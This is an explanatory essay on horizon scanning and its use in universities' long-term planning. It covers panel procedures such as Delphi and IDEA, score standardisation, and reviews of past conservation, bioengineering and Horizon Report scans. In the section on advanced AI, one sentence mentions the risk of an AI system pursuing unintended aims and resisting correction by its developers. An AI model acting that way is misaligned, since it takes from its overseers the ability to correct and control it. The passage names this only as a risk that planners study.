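# Horizon scanning for risks from advanced AI and other emerging technologies, and its use in universities' long-term decisions

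## What is horizon scanning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for and sorting of early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet widely recognised. Governments use it to look beyond the next election, health services to learn of new treatments before they reach hospitals, and conservation scientists to find pressures on wildlife that few colleagues have begun to study. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, including the possibility that AI could do damage on a very large scale. A scan usually ends in a short list of possible developments, with reasons for taking each one seriously. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) treats choosing which developments to act on as a later step, for which planners have other tools.

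A scan starts with signals. Each is a piece of evidence that something may be changing, such as a paper, a product or an incident. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face. The tweet is unverified and may mean nothing, but it could be the first of a series that points to a new threat. Signals that are faint, ambiguous or little noticed when they first appear are called weak signals. When several signals suggest the same change, a scanner can write them up as an issue, which is a possible development described in a few sentences. The scan's panel is the group of people who submit issues, discuss them, and then score and rank them. Other writers use these terms loosely. The literature review *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals* sets out various definitions of "weak signal" and calls for more clarity.

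Officials who usually want evidence before they act may have difficulty using weak signals. The futures researcher Wendy Schultz, whom Wintle and colleagues cite, saw a contradiction between evidence-based policy, which requires a body of proof, and scanning, which looks for issues that do not have one yet. A signal can also be right about the direction of a change and wrong about its form. *Environmental Scanning*, a guide for American college planners from the early 1990s, offered the growing number of interactive videodiscs and CD-ROMs as a possible sign of a major change in how information reaches students. That change did happen, but mostly through the web, and the discs disappeared. A college would have done better to treat the signal as a reason to think about digital teaching than as a reason to buy disc players.

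### From managers' reading habits to government programmes

The practice began in business schools. In 1967 Francis Aguilar published a study of how managers pick up information about the world outside their firms, which he called scanning the environment. *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning* (Choo, 2001) defines environmental scanning as acquiring and using information about outside events, trends and relationships that would help managers plan. Aguilar found that managers put very different degrees of effort into this. A manager might read the newspaper for no particular purpose, notice that an item in it bore on the firm, ask around about a specific question, or set up a formal, methodical search, which is the only one of the four that looks much like a modern horizon scan.

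Igor Ansoff, a theorist of corporate strategy, supplied the idea of the weak signal after the oil crisis of the 1970s. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught by the crisis were surprised despite having modern forecasting and planning systems. Lack of such systems had been the usual explanation for the surprises that had overtaken large companies since the early 1950s. Ansoff proposed that managers start responding while the warnings were still too incomplete for anyone to estimate their impact or work out a full response.

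It is harder to establish whether scanning improves an organisation's performance. One study that Choo reviews compared 28 US corporations that practised environmental scanning with 22 that did not, and found that those that scanned had better price-earnings ratios for their industries between 1975 and 1980. But prosperous firms can more easily afford planning staff, so this kind of comparison doesn't show whether the scanning or the prosperity came first.

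American colleges took up environmental scanning early. *Environmental Scanning Activities in Higher Education* (Morrison, 1986) collects accounts from 15 of them. A 1991 survey of two-year colleges, reported in *Environmental Scanning*, found that 40 per cent of respondents did some form of it. Fewer than a third of those that scanned did so continuously, and the rest mostly scanned occasionally, during a planning cycle or in response to a crisis.

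The phrase "horizon scanning" became common later, largely through public bodies. In 1997, 27 policymakers and researchers from 12 countries met at a European workshop on the early detection of new health technologies. Britain's environment department adopted a formal definition in 2002 that stressed developments at the margins of current thinking. Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared a scanning service since 2004, according to the OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021), and Canada has had a central foresight organisation since 2009. In conservation, a panel of about 25 experts scans each year and publishes its top 15 issues in a journal. Disease monitors such as ProMED and HealthMap use software to gather reports from the internet, which people then judge.

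The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by groups ranging from single government units to international initiatives. It notes that early signals remain difficult to interpret, which was the problem Ansoff addressed half a century ago.

### Looking for new issues and watching old ones

An exploratory scan looks for issues nobody has listed yet, while an issue-centred scan watches known issues for signals that they are growing or fading. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues (2012) give the clearest account of how the two work in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, which draws on their own work in a European research project on emerging science and technology.

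In an exploratory scan, the project's analysts began with a deliberately loose search profile. They combined words such as "breakthrough", "crisis" or "promising" with terms for a policy field, such as health care or energy, and searched research papers, conference proceedings, blogs and social media. Experts then sifted the results. They judged the possible issue behind each signal rather than the signal alone, asking whether the issue was plausible, how much it could matter and whether policymakers already had a policy for it. The analysts then grouped the remaining results into candidate issues. However, Amanatidou and colleagues doubt the quality and even the novelty of results from a completely unfocused search.

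An issue-centred scan starts with what the project called a primary signal, usually an article that tells a whole story, from findings available today to a large effect later on, and says what someone ought to decide now. The story includes things that should happen if it is true, so the analyst can list and look for secondary signals that would support it or count against it. Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating hypotheses and issue-centred scanning to evaluating them. They warn that an issue with plenty of supporting signals can still change course because of a wild card, their term for a sudden, improbable event with a high impact.

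An organisation that only runs exploratory scans will produce a new list of issues each year without learning how the previous year's issues developed, while one that only monitors known issues will be surprised by new ones. Amanatidou and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and a university would probably need both in the long run.

Both kinds of scan need some protection against the interests of the people doing them, usually a checklist called STEEP (social, technological, economic, environmental and political). Scanners use it to decide where to look and, later, to check what is missing from the signals they have collected. Variants add law (PESTLE) or values (STEEPV). The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, advises teams to count the items under each heading so that no single heading, such as technology, crowds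 out the rest.

AI makes the STEEP headings less useful for sorting trends. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, asks an expert panel each year to name the main trends in teaching and learning under these headings. Campus Technology's *Educause Adds Honorary AI Category to Horizon Report* (2024) recounts that the panel found AI-related trends under all five headings for the first time that year, and the organisers added a separate AI category. A scanner who files AI only under "technological" misses most of its effects. The headings are still useful for generating questions about a given AI product, such as who will trust it, who pays and who loses income, how much electricity it needs and which regulator will object.

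### One development, four methods

A horizon scanner, a forecaster, a scenario planner and a risk manager would each write something different about AI tutors that explain material, set exercises and answer questions during hours that a university lecturer or teaching assistant used to cover. The details below are invented for illustration, except where a source is named.

The scanner might describe an issue this way: "AI tutors take over first-year problem classes. Universities save money, but doctoral students lose the paid work through which they learn to teach." The scanner would then list the signals, perhaps a new product, a pilot at one university and published research. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), a study of how perceptions of AI in higher education changed between 2024 and 2026, found that staff and students increasingly saw AI as an ordinary part of coursework, but that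 students had become less confident in their instructors' use of AI-generated teaching materials. The first finding makes the issue more plausible and the second makes it less so, and a careful scanner would record both. The entry needs no date or probability. Its purpose is to alert people who had thought only about the savings to the loss of teaching apprenticeships. A panel would then score it against other issues, using the procedure described in the next section.

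A forecast gives a probability or date for a defined event, so it has to be more precise than an issue in a scan. For example, a forecaster might give a 35 per cent chance that, by September 2030, at least ten British universities will let an AI tutor take a quarter or more of the scheduled teaching hours in some first-year course. In 2030 anyone can check whether this happened, and over many such questions one can tell good forecasters from bad ones. A single issue in a scan is much harder to mark right or wrong.

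Manuals often draw the contrast with forecasting differently. The Government Office for Science describes forecasting models as projections of past trends that rest on a fixed view of how a system works, which makes them less reliable the further ahead they project. That is a fair criticism of a model that predicts staff numbers from student numbers, since it assumes that teaching will keep needing the same amount of staff time. It is less fair to forecasters who use judgement, because they can estimate the probability of a break with the past as easily as that of a continuation. But they can't estimate the chance that doctoral students will lose their teaching work until someone has noticed that this might happen, and the purpose of horizon scanning is to identify such possibilities.

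A scenario describes one possible future, which planners use to test plans and not as a prediction. They would write at least two. In one, AI tutors are cheap and good, students come to campus mainly to use laboratories and be with other students, and large lecture theatres stand empty. In another, a run of bad errors by the tutors leads an accrediting body to insist on human teaching, and universities that have laid off their teaching assistants cannot replace them in time. The planners would then ask how a real proposal, such as a new lecture block, would fare in each scenario. Neither scenario needs to be likely. The exercise is useful if it shows that the lecture block would be a poor choice in one of them, and the planners find that they could build it with movable walls for a little more money.

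The last document, the risk register, is the one a university is most likely to have already. It lists the risks the institution has recognised, normally with scores for likelihood and impact, a named owner and an action to reduce the risk. The entry here might read "Supplier of AI tutor fails in mid-semester. Likelihood 2, impact 4. Owner: director of digital education. Action: keep staff on call to take over classes." This is useful, and it leads to action much more directly than anything in the scan. But a register begins with risks that people can already name, and scoring tends to rank unfamiliar ones low. The Government Office for Science sorts scan results on a similar grid of likelihood and impact, and it tells teams to report high-impact developments even when their probability is low.

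In practice the methods inform one another. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* has countries scan for weak signals first and then use scenarios to explore how the risks might unfold and interact. *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* proposes writing the scenarios first, to help scanners recognise which weak signals are important. A university could use either order, so long as it doesn't mistake a high score in a scan for a high probability.

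### Lead time, advanced AI and universities

Lead time is the time between a usable signal and the effect it warns of. A rumour ten years before an event is worth little if no sensible person would act on it. Waiting for stronger evidence makes a decision easier to defend but leaves less time to carry it out. College planners worried about lead time well before the current wave of AI, and *Environmental Scanning* opens with the complaint that it was shrinking for decision-makers.

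Advanced AI here means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across much intellectual work, including AI research. People could misuse such systems, for instance to design a pathogen or attack computer networks. Developers could lose control of a system that pursues aims they did not intend and resists correction. Even if AI worked as intended and no one misused it, it could disrupt society by changing jobs, courts or elections faster than people can adapt. Some researchers think the worst outcomes amount to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge has produced horizon scans since 2017 with such dangers in mind. Most harm from AI would be far less severe, though, and a scan limited to extinction risks would miss much of what a university has to plan for.

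Universities are an interesting case because they make commitments slowly and keep them for a long time. A building, a permanent academic post or a degree programme can outlast several generations of technology. Universities also employ many of the people who produce the relevant knowledge, from computer scientists to labour economists, so a university can start scanning for the effects of AI by asking its own staff.

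## How does a panel get from a long list to a short one?

The issue about AI tutors would reach a panel as one of perhaps a hundred, and any given member would know little about most of them. Many scans sort the list with a version of the Delphi method, in which members score items anonymously, see the group's answers and then score again. Conservation scientists have used one version for their annual scan since 2009, and researchers in other fields have copied it. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, started with 96 issues from 26 people, narrowed them to 35 for discussion and published 15.

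### The conservation procedure

The organisers first have to decide what they are looking for. In a 2024 chapter on the procedure, Wintle and colleagues advise them to settle how broad the topic is, which region it covers, how many years ahead to look, who should take part and who will use the results. A trial search can reveal a poorly framed question. Scanners working for the US Forest Service started with "natural resources and the environment", found this too broad and narrowed it to forests. The 2026 conservation panel wanted little-known issues that could affect biodiversity within five to ten years, so its organisers dropped six submissions about current geopolitical shifts in funding.

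Members usually spend several months reading papers, going to conferences and asking colleagues for ideas. Each then submits short summaries of two to five issues. In 2026, the 26 members consulted about 700 other people for the long list.

A facilitator takes the names off the summaries and circulates them. Each member privately scores every issue from 1 to 1,000 for how well it suits a horizon scan, normally judged by some mixture of novelty, plausibility and potential impact (in 2026, novelty and impact). Because a single score covers all the criteria, a very new issue of middling importance can get the same score as an important one that is only fairly new. Kemp, Adam and colleagues considered scoring each criterion separately for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, but decided that this would mean more work for little benefit. Scoring is tedious and people are tired by the end of the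 list, so the conservation organisers gave each member one of three differently ordered lists to keep the same issues from always coming last.

Scores only partly determine the shortlist. After merging duplicates, the 2026 panel had 88 issues to score. The organisers then combined two more that overlapped. They also removed one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered, and replaced them with the next two in the ranking. Three issues counted as too well known because more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of them. Members could argue for keeping a well-known issue or bringing back a low-scoring one, and they saved one issue this way. The resulting shortlist had 35 issues.

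Each member then investigated four or five shortlisted issues that someone else had submitted, so each issue had three or four investigators. Organisers usually pick investigators who are not specialists in the subject. Wintle and colleagues explain that non-specialists should have fewer preconceptions, and that the specialists will contribute what they know at the workshop anyway. The investigators look for evidence both for and against each issue.

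The workshop took place in September 2025, with 23 members in the room and three online. They discussed the issues one at a time, asking whether each was really new and how much it could matter, and privately rescored each one right after discussing it. The organisers announced the 15 chosen issues only at the end, which made it harder for members to adjust their later scores to help a favourite. The chosen issues included the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on farmland, the fibre-optic cable that military drones leave behind, and AI models small enough to run on battery-powered sensors in remote places.

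### How the IDEA protocol differs from standard Delphi

In a standard Delphi exercise, the experts never talk to one another. A facilitator sends out a questionnaire, reports the group's answers back and repeats the process. Originally, the rounds continued until the answers came close to a consensus. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) points out that answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Experts who can't talk may also keep interpreting the same question differently. An ordinary meeting would clear up the misunderstanding, but it would also let senior or confident people sway everyone else.

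The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is meant to keep the benefit of a meeting without that drawback. Each expert looks into the question and answers it privately. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them openly with a facilitator's help. Afterwards, each gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so decision-makers can still see how far they differ. They lose some anonymity, since people tend to reveal their opinions when they argue, but they can change their minds, or refuse to, without anyone knowing.

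The conservation procedure already has most of these features, and Kemp and colleagues describe their own very similar scan as an application of IDEA. But the protocol's designers intended it for numerical estimates. To estimate an event's probability, they ask each expert for a lower bound, then an upper bound, then a best estimate, so that the best estimate does not anchor the other two. Scan panels generally give one score with no range. Kemp and colleagues considered collecting ranges but decided against it because experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty. Hanea and colleagues' data give this decision some support, since forecasters who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

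Those data come from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011. Five university teams competed over four years to predict political, economic and military events. In the team that used IDEA, 150 people answered at least one question in both rounds, and together they covered 155 questions. They worked remotely, in groups of about ten, and ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. The organisers marked the answers with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't.

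Most participants had better average scores after the discussion than before it, and they also gave narrower ranges. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion in between, so some or all of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question a second time. Participants who posted more comments and shared more material tended to be more accurate, though they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Discussion could also lead everyone into the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also uses forecasts of geopolitical events, reports only a modest loss of independence, and a gain in group accuracy that made up for it.

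*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compared IDEA with a simple average of forecasts and with a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of its probability. IDEA performed well against both, but some results were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect some important effects. Kemp and colleagues cite the study as evidence that structured methods outperform prediction markets, but it can't support a claim that strong.

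*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a much larger experiment, in which more than 2,400 forecasters were randomly assigned either to a market or to polls that asked for probabilities, and tested on 261 events. The market was more accurate than the plain average of the polls, but polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers used better statistical methods to combine the answers. So how organisers combine people's judgements matters a good deal, as well as whether they let people talk.

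One way to combine judgments is to give more weight to people with a good record. In the 2018 study, a group made up of the previous year's best performers did better than the other groups, and weighting its members by past accuracy helped slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. A horizon scan can't easily do this because its panel members have no record of right and wrong answers, so everyone's score normally counts the same.

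All of these tests used events that either happened by a given date or didn't. The issues in a scan are harder to score, and even a rough check takes years. The 2009 conservation scan, for example, was reviewed ten years later. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), acknowledge the old criticism that opinion is passed off as systematic prediction in Delphi studies, which gives people too much confidence in the results. They reply that they only want to structure a group's judgement where good data don't exist, and that they believe the method's benefits carry over to scanning. That is reasonable for some of the benefits, since discussion should help people understand what an issue means whether or not they are estimating a probability. But the forecasting tournament couldn't test whether discussion helps them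 pick the right issues.

### Combining scores from people who use the scale differently

On a scale of 1 to 1,000, one panel member may use everything from 5 to 990, while another puts nearly every issue between 400 and 600. If the organisers average the raw scores, the first member has far more influence on the order. The organisers of the 2017 and 2020 bioengineering scans therefore converted each score to a z-score by subtracting that member's average and dividing by that member's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A z-score shows how far above or below the member's average an issue came, relative to that spread.

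A small invented example shows what this can do to a ranking. Two people score three issues from 0 to 10.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Scorer B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| **Average of raw scores** | **7.5** | **6.5** | **2.5** |
| Scorer A, standardised | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| Scorer B, standardised | 0.00 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| **Average of standardised scores** | **0.53** | **0.75** | **−1.28** |

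Scorer A's scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.74, while scorer B's have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. (These are population standard deviations, calculated by dividing by the number of scores, three, rather than by two.) A prefers the first issue to the second by three points, and B prefers the second to the first by one point, so the first issue ranks higher in the raw average. Standardising shrinks A's preference to 0.80 and increases B's to 1.22, which moves the second issue above the first.

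Standardising is appropriate if A and B differ only in their scoring habits, because it gives a cautious scorer as much say as a bold one. It is a mistake if the spread of their scores reflects their views. If B really thinks that all three issues are about equally good, standardising turns a slight preference into a strong one. It also makes the ranking of the first two issues depend on the third. If A had given the third issue 5 instead of 0, the first issue would have won by 0.69 to 0.42, although neither scorer had changed their mind about the first two. This is mainly a danger with short lists, because a single score has much less effect on the standard deviation in a list of 70 or 80 issues.

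The conservation organisers instead convert each member's scores to ranks and take the median rank for each issue. In the example, the first two issues would tie, with one first place and one second place each. Ranks prevent members from gaining influence by using extreme scores, but a median can hide the view of a large minority. If 12 of 26 members put an issue first and the other 14 put it thirtieth, its median rank is 30, the same as if all 26 had ranked it thirtieth. This may not matter much for most conservation issues. In a scan for unlikely disasters, where a few members may know something the others don't, the organisers should look at the spread of scores before they drop an issue.

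### Two bioengineering scans, three years apart

The two bioengineering scans are unusually comparable because the second group set out to repeat the first group's method with only small changes. CSER, the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, ran the first scan with partners in Cambridge and Oxford and reports that it took five months.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 27 people | 38 people |
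| Where they came from | UK and US | Six continents |
| Issues on the long list | 70 | 83 |
| Issues on the shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |

Both groups sorted their final 20 issues by whether they might matter within five years, in five to ten, or later. They didn't rank the issues, because the scores were too close together. The 2017 list included human genome editing, automated tools for designing organisms and the use of engineered microbes to make illegal drugs. The 2020 list had some related entries, such as vaccines produced in plants and new sources of replacement organs, but most of it was different. It had more about politics and money, including government use of DNA databases and the influence of philanthropists on research.

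Kemp and colleagues give three main reasons for the change. They had widened the definition of bioengineering, half of the panel was new (and included more social scientists), and both the science and the wider world had changed. The new definition can't explain much by itself, since by their count it let in only two of the 20 issues. One was a new kind of electronic probe that can fuse with living neurons. In 2017 the panel had voted to remove "brain–machine interfaces" from its final list as outside the field. Kemp and colleagues note that all of the research behind the probes was less than three years old, so both the wider definition and the new research favoured including them.

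Another reason is probably that both panels looked for novelty. Half of the second panel had worked on the first scan, and those members would have had little reason to submit the same issues again or score them highly. An issue can therefore drop off a later list because it has become familiar, even as it grows more important.

The discussion also reshuffled the 2020 list. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. It may have, but 13 of the 38 members missed the workshop, so the people scoring were not quite the same. Choosing 20 issues at random from the shortlist of 41 would also have produced about ten from outside the original top 20, so a place in that top 20 barely predicted which shortlisted issues would make the final list. Either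 the discussion was very persuasive or the scores were too noisy to distinguish between fairly good issues. Both are reasons to keep a generous shortlist.

The second scan also tried a new way to stop the panel from overlooking unlikely but serious developments. The organisers secretly asked two members to submit more speculative issues, and asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair put forward nine issues. Six reached the shortlist and four, or 44 per cent, reached the final list, compared with 24 per cent of all issues on the long list. Two people are too few to prove that the role made the difference, as they may just have been good at finding issues. But the experiment took almost no extra resources and is worth repeating.

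### Who is invited, and how much they agree

The choice of panel members shapes a list more than any later step, because the members both supply the issues and judge them. The 2017 organisers deliberately left out policymakers and acknowledged that their panel reflected scholars and inventors more than industry. The 2020 panel was more international, but most members still came from richer countries. But the effect of a panel's make-up is hard to predict. Medical issues dominated the 2017 list even though more of the panel worked on food, farming and the environment than on medicine. The same uncertainty applies to any scan that starts from the contacts of one or two universities, including the scan of AI and higher education run from Cambridge and Columbia.

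An open call brings in ideas from people the organisers have never met, but the later choice still depends on a fairly small group. Wintle and colleagues' chapter describes a scan of Antarctic science for which researchers submitted about 1,000 questions online. A group of 75 people, chosen by nomination and voting, then met and cut the list to 80.

The 2017 organisers measured their panel's agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. In the first round it was 0.150. The organisers rightly called this highly significant, since unrelated rankings would almost never match this well by chance. They also called the agreement "substantial", which is generous. The median correlation between two members' rankings was only 0.11, so one member's ranking was very little help in guessing another's, and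 just 48 of the 210 pairs of members showed a statistically significant match.

Averaging such scores is still useful. The 210 pairs imply 21 scorers, and the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to estimate the reliability of an average, suggests that a second panel of that size, drawn from the same pool of people, would produce a ranking that correlates with the first at about 0.7. That is good enough to separate most of the strong issues on a long list from most of the weak ones, but not to decide which of two similar issues deserves the last place on the short list. A panel from another country or profession might agree with the first one much less.

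### How broad an issue can be, and who has heard of it

Broad issues have an unfair advantage in scoring. "Regulation of bioengineering" contains dozens of smaller issues, so nearly everyone can find something important in it, but it is already well known and too vague to guide a decision. The 2017 organisers dealt with this by sending members one example, research that could be used for good or harm, at five levels of detail. Level 1 was the whole topic, and level 5 was a single American symposium about pausing certain experiments. They wanted issues at about level 3, such as the changing regulation of "gain-of-function" experiments, which are one type of this research. By the same standard, "AI in education" is too broad, one university's pilot of a tutoring product is too narrow, and "AI tutors take over first-year problem classes" is about right.

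Decisions to merge or split issues have a similar effect. At the end of the 2017 workshop, the panel decided that one of its top 20 issues was an example of another. It merged the two, so the issue in 21st place got onto the list.

Panels usually test novelty by asking each member whether they have heard of an issue. The conservation scan uses the answers as a filter, with the 55 per cent limit, though issues over the limit can still be kept. The bioengineering organisers used the answers to inform the discussion, without a fixed limit, and ended up with much more familiar issues. On average, 69 per cent of the 2020 panel had heard of each issue on the final list, so most of that list might have failed the conservation test.

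Which approach is better depends on who will read the results. The 2017 organisers wanted issues that were little known outside bioengineering, and a panel of bioengineers can't measure that by asking its own members. A university's computer scientists may likewise have known for years about an issue its finance committee has never heard of, and a strict filter based on what the computer scientists know would remove it. The organisers of a university scan could instead ask a few of the people who will have to act on it whether they have heard of each issue.

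A novelty filter also removes some of the largest known dangers. The 2017 panel left out the extreme risks posed by small, malicious groups with growing access to resources, because bioengineers already discussed those risks widely. Wintle and colleagues stress that the panel did not think the omitted issues were less important. A planner who treated the final 20 issues as a list of the main risks in bioengineering would therefore miss one of the most serious.

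## How often have scans picked out what later mattered?

People who review an old scan usually check what became of each item on the list. This doesn't reveal what the panel left out, so a scan can look accurate after ten years even if it omitted the most serious danger in its field. A proper test measures both precision, the share of listed issues that came to matter, and recall, the share of important developments that the list included.

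Suppose 40 developments turn out to matter to a university over ten years. At the start, a cautious panel lists ten issues, eight of which are among the 40. Its precision is 80 per cent, but its recall is only 20 per cent because it misses the other 32. A bolder panel lists 30 issues, 15 of which come to matter, so its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 37.5 per cent. If it takes only an afternoon to look into an issue that comes to nothing, the university would be better off with the bolder panel.

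Precision is much easier to measure than recall. To measure recall, someone has to list everything that came to matter, preferably without looking at the scan first, and people will disagree about what belongs on the list. The test also has to account for lead time, because a panel can raise its precision by listing things that are already happening.

Health services have come closest to a full test. Their scanners look for new drugs, devices and diagnostic tests, and official assessments later record which ones health systems took seriously. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) treated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre like the results of a medical test. Doctors judge such a test by its sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of sick patients it detects, and by its precision, which is the share of its positive results that are right. According to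 the paper, nobody had quantified the accuracy of such an early warning system before.

Later evaluations have often been less demanding. Spain's scanning programme for medical technologies other than drugs listed 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 per cent of those from the programme's main sources had received a full assessment, in every case three years after the scanners spotted them. That is a useful lead time, but the technologies listed in 2022 and 2023 had hardly had time to reach an assessment, and the scan may itself have influenced which ones the assessors chose. The summary doesn't say how many of the technologies that received a full assessment the scanners had missed.

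In *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared the 20 technologies that their Singaporean agency had assessed in depth with a Canadian agency's list of the top ten trends. They found that 14 of the 20 (70 per cent) fitted one of the trends. Those 14 fall into only five fields, such as AI for diagnostics and wearable devices, so the other five Canadian trends seem to have had no match, which puts recall at roughly half. The 70 per cent measures only how far the two agencies agreed, and they could both have been wrong.

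These results are hard to compare, partly because health scanners have no standard guidance on how to report what they did, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out.

### The conservation scan of 2009

The annual conservation scan grew out of a failure to foresee the environmental harm from biofuels. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that President George W. Bush announced a programme in 2006 to promote biofuels and that the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed this harm, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, who went on to organise the scans, thought they could have foreseen it if they had been looking for it.

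In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited the 15 issues from the first scan, a decade after it was done. According to Wintle and colleagues, the team wrote a short review of what had happened to each issue, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and had a panel score how its importance had changed, using a Delphi-style procedure.

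| What had happened by the time of the review | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

The five most successful entries included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. One of the less successful was about changes in denitrifying bacteria, which convert nitrates in soil and water into nitrogen gas.

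The scan's precision was therefore 33 per cent if only widespread effects count as a success, or 73 per cent if moderate effects count too. Either figure is respectable for a panel that was trying to find issues few people knew about. But the review had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the panel's choices. The obvious comparison would be with the issues that members submitted in 2009 and the panel rejected. If half of those also had moderate or widespread effects, much of the scan's success would be due to the months of reading, and less of it to the scoring.

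Eight of the review's nine authors also co-wrote *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, the paper that presented the original 15 issues, so most of the reviewers were judging their own list. Counting articles gives some protection against bias, since the counts don't depend on anyone's opinion of the scan. However, researchers publish more papers every year on almost every topic, and the original paper has been cited hundreds of times, so it may have contributed to some of the growth that the reviewers counted as evidence that it was right.

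The scan's recall is unknown because nobody has listed the developments that mattered most to conservation after 2009 and checked how many the panel had included. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to study the issues that scans missed. Sutherland and Ockendon, who organise the scans, write that they have struggled to find panel members with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, so some of the missed issues may be in that area. Such a gap in expertise would lower a scan's recall without affecting its precision.

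The best evidence in the scan's favour is a survey in which researchers asked 12 conservation organisations, in 2010 and again in 2018, what they knew about each of the 15 issues. In 2010, 77 per cent had not heard of the microplastics issue, 54 per cent of synthetic meat and 31 per cent of mobile sensing. (These percentages correspond to ten, seven and four out of 13, so there may have been one more respondent than the reports say.) The issues were therefore new to many of the people who would have to deal with them, so the panel cannot have succeeded just by listing what everyone already knew. Awareness of most issues had grown by 2018, though probably more because of news coverage than the scan.

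The scan was also cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon put the total annual budget at £9,000, which presumably leaves out most of the experts' time. At that price, conservationists can easily accept three issues that never emerge for every five that turn out to be important.

### The Horizon Report

Universities have had their own technology scan since 2004, when the New Media Consortium, an American education technology group, published the first *Horizon Report*. For many years, each edition named six technologies and sorted them into three adoption windows: a year or less, two to three years, and four to five years. This made the report much easier to check than the conservation scan, because naming a technology and a window is close to making a forecast.

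The first edition of the Horizon Report predicted that colleges would adopt "learning objects" and scalable vector graphics within a year, and "knowledge webs" and context-aware computing within four to five. Audrey Watters, who reproduced that list in Hack Education (2015), complained that the report never revisited its earlier predictions, so readers could not tell why trends appeared, vanished and sometimes came back. She extracted the lists from the old PDFs so that people could compare them. In Hack Education's *A Horizon Report History*, she explains that the missing history bothered her more than the wrong predictions. Without that history, she thought, the report did little more than tell colleges that everything was changing and that they had better buy something.

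Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, made a similar comparison when the 2015 edition came out. The previous four editions had all listed games and gamification (using points, levels and quests to motivate students) as two to three years away. The 2015 edition omitted them without explanation. It also listed "bring your own device", meaning students using their own phones and laptops in class, for the first time, as a year or less away. Downes noticed that some entries, such as e-books, described things that had already happened. He counted learning analytics, the use of data about students to improve teaching, as the one major success.

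His examples show three ways a report can fail. Gamification was a false alarm, which lowered the report's precision. The report missed students' own devices, at least until the last minute, which lowered its recall. Listing e-books would count as a success on both measures, but it gave no lead time, so it was of little use to anyone planning ahead.

EDUCAUSE took over the Horizon Report after the consortium suddenly closed in December 2017, and the 2019 edition was the first to look back at its past predictions. *New 'Horizon Report' Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong* (Young, 2019) quotes Susan Grajek, an EDUCAUSE vice president, who said that people had criticised the report for predicting technologies that still hadn't arrived. The new section, "Fail or Scale", had essays on gamification, augmented and mixed reality, and adaptive learning, in which software adjusts the material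 to each student's progress.

The table shows some of the report's adoption windows, with the dates they imply.

| Technology | Edition | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamification | 2012 | 2–3 years | 2014–15 |
| Augmented and mixed reality | 2016 | 2–3 years | 2018–19 |
| | 2018 | 4–5 years | 2022–23 |
| | 2019 | 2–3 years | 2021–22 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2019 | 2–3 years | 2021–22 |
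| Virtual assistants | 2019 | 4–5 years | 2023–24 |
| Blockchain | 2019 | 4–5 years | 2023–24 |

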